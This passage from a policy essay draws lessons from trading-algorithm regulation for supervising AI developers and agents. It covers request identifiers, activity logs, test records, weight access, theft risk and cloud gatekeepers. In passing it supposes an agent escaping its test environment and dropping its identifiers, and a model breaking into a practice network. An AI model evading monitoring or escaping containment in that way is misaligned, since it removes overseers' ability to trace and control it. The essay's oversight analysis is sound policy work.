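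Even this table can turn into form-filling. By next year, Larch might copy "300 attempts" without asking whether 300 is still enough. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a similar problem in a US government scheme for sharing information on cyber threats. Many companies joined, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. The PRA did better with Citigroup by asking about 11 specific issues, and the bank admitted weaknesses on all of them. An AI supervisor could similarly add a few new questions each year, based on recent incidents, and repeat some tests without saying in advance which ones.

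### Codes that lead back to a model

Algorithm identifiers let a trading supervisor trace a burst of orders to one program before contacting the firm. This works because the exchange independently records every order. General AI models have no equivalent of the exchange, and an identifier attached to a piece of text would be lost as soon as someone retyped it.

AI agents resemble trading algorithms more closely because they act on other organisations' computers, which keep their own records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which cites the CFTC's reporting system for large traders, argues for identifiers and activity logs. If a hospital's booking system received 4,000 login attempts in a minute, and each carried a code for the model version and the account that ran it, the hospital could immediately block requests with that code and ask the provider who held the account.

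The provider's servers should attach the code as the request leaves, because an agent that had escaped its test environment could leave it off. Trading firms similarly place their controls on a server that every order must pass through. The provider should also log the model version, safeguard setting and account for every request it handles, including those that never reach another organisation. Privacy law will limit how long it can keep the content of requests, but these three facts take up little space and reveal little about what the user wrote.

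Criminals will not use the codes. They can run published weights or send requests through a service that removes the codes, so the codes will mostly help with accidents and careless customers. If most agents' requests carry codes, a website could also treat unmarked agents with more suspicion, although it would sometimes mistake a person for an agent.

### What an executive can sign

The certifications that Knight and Wilson-Davis produced identified a signatory but provided almost no other information, because nobody had done the tests needed to support them. A signed statement is useful only if the signatory can know whether it is true. The chief executive of an AI company can't know that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the testers may have missed it. A certificate stating that the model is safe would therefore be either a guess or legal boilerplate.

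A useful certificate would be limited to facts the executive can know, such as whether the filing includes every test the company ran, whether the released version differs from the tested one, and whether senior staff objected to the release. The head of the testing team should sign the results separately, because the person who decides on the release has a commercial reason to interpret them favorably.

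The FCA's two attestations after its 2025 review were also narrow, covering steps the firms had taken or would take. An AI supervisor could ask for the same kind of attestation when a developer promises to repair a safeguard, and then test the safeguard.

### Reading weights and reading code

The CFTC's plan to inspect source code failed, but European authorities can demand nearly everything else about a trading firm's algorithms. Access to code is useful only if inspectors can understand the code. An inspector reading the 2010 selling program could have found the line that set sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, noticed that no line set a minimum price, and predicted trouble in a thin market.

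The weights of an AI model have no such lines. They are billions of numbers, or more, that together determine each answer, and no single number is an instruction to "explain how to attack a power station". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares questioning a model with crash-testing a car, and access to the weights with being able to inspect every part as well. The comparison slightly overstates what access to weights reveals, because a mechanic knows what a brake is for, but nobody can yet say what most of a model's numbers do.

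Inspectors would therefore get more from experimenting with the weights than from reading them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that people with access to the weights can search for attacks more efficiently, diagnose a model's faults better, and train it further to bring out knowledge it normally withholds. Further training matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, since users will be able to train them too.

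Some of this is possible without the weights. A developer can show testers the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which is weaker access than the weights but stronger access than the answers alone. If a model would answer a dangerous request 2 percent of the time, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 13 percent chance of seeing only refusals. With the probabilities, the tester could see after a single request that the model might well have begun its reply differently.

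Theft is a bigger danger with model weights than with trading code. A stolen trading program needs fast connections and current data, and rivals will soon adapt to it. Stolen weights are the finished product, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

In his 2016 dissent, Giancarlo described a former employee of another financial regulator who had downloaded thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them back. He also said that the CFTC's existing special calls had led to accidental disclosures of confidential information. Because of these risks, a supervisor should never hold a copy of a frontier model's weights.

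### Who may look, and where

Giancarlo's proposal that officials read code at the owner's premises suits AI models even better than trading algorithms, because running a large model takes expensive equipment that the developer already has. Inspectors would bring their tests, run them on an isolated machine and take away the results. They could first compare the model file's fingerprint with the one in the register, to make sure the developer had not given them a safer version than the one registered.

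The developer would control the building and could watch the tests, so it might learn the supervisor's questions and train its next model to answer them. Inspectors would need some machines whose records the developer can't read. The developer will resist this on security grounds, so a regulator should settle on a compromise before an emergency.

Internal test records should be easier for supervisors to get. Trading engineers who investigate a strange trade look at the logs before the code, and the same order makes sense for AI. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, investigators will usually learn more from the log of its actions than from its weights. Test records also include failed attempts and internal disagreements that system cards leave out. European supervisors can ask trading firms for details of their tests without a vote, and AI supervisors should be able to do the same.

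Regulators should have to meet a higher standard before they run experiments on a model's weights. The CFTC's revised plan would have required a vote of the commissioners for access to source code, but that did not resolve Giancarlo's complaints that the code's owners had no say and that enforcement staff could get the code without a subpoena.

An AI law could address both complaints. A panel that does not work for the supervisor would vote on each request, after giving the developer a few days to argue that the request is too broad or that more limited access would be enough. If inspectors found signs of an offence, enforcement staff would need a subpoena to get the evidence. In an emergency, the supervisor could begin at once and put its case to the panel afterwards.

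The vote would take time, and a panel that always said yes would be of little use to the developer. The few developers involved would also face the same panel repeatedly, which could make its members too friendly or too suspicious. But the vote would be better for the supervisor than losing the power entirely, as the CFTC did.

Giancarlo predicted that other regulators would copy the CFTC and demand the code behind phones, search engines and driverless cars. He was right that such demands would spread, as the EU has since given the European Commission the power to request access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code. But the Commission gained this power through legislation that defines when it may be used, whereas the CFTC tried to extend its powers by a rule of its own.

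Trade secrets justify withholding some records more than others. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl warn in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that forcing companies to open their systems could harm innovation by exposing valuable intellectual property. For an AI developer, the most valuable secrets are probably its training methods and data. A record that a model broke into a practice network in 12 of 300 attempts reveals neither, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold it.

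### Clouds and interfaces as gatekeepers

The SEC's Market Access Rule made brokers check every order, and nobody had to define an algorithm first. The rule relied on the fact that traders can reach an exchange only through a broker or by becoming one. It worked less well when the broker set its limits too high, as Merrill Lynch did.

A company that sells access to an AI model through an interface is in a similar position. It can identify customers, cap their requests, suspend an account and refuse certain uses. Some of these companies sell models that others developed, so the law should place the duties on them directly and require them to share logs with the developer after an incident. Ghetti and colleagues criticize MiFID II for leaving out the software's developers. The state AI laws instead put most of the burden on developers and little on the companies that resell their models.

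Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer is using but usually not what the customer is doing with them. That is still enough to check how much computation a training run used. A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, takes about 116 days. A cloud company would notice usage on that scale in its invoices.

If cloud companies reported such customers, a state could check which developers were over its threshold without relying on what they declare, as the CFTC could have done with its own trading records. The check would miss developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers, so those companies would need an independent audit of their computing use.

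Gatekeepers also have conflicts of interest. Azzutti and colleagues point out that stock exchanges monitor trading firms while competing for their business, and that a trading firm may even run its own trading venue. The conflict is at least as strong in AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power and have invested in AI developers, and a cloud company that suspends a large customer may lose it to a competitor. Penalties for ignoring obvious warnings would have to be large enough to matter compared with that loss.

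An exchange also sees only the trading on its own platform. A person planning an attack could ask one AI provider to find a weakness, another to write the code and a third to disguise it. Each request might look harmless, and only someone who saw all three could recognise the plan.

Aviation offers one way to combine such fragments. Airlines and manufacturers send safety reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation funded by the US government, and Mitre circulates them without names. According to CSIS, this reduces companies' fear of legal trouble and reputational damage. A neutral body could match warning signs from AI providers in the same way, if the law allowed providers to share details of suspicious accounts. Anonymity would be much harder to keep than in aviation, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they could often guess whose model a report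 of unusual behaviour described.
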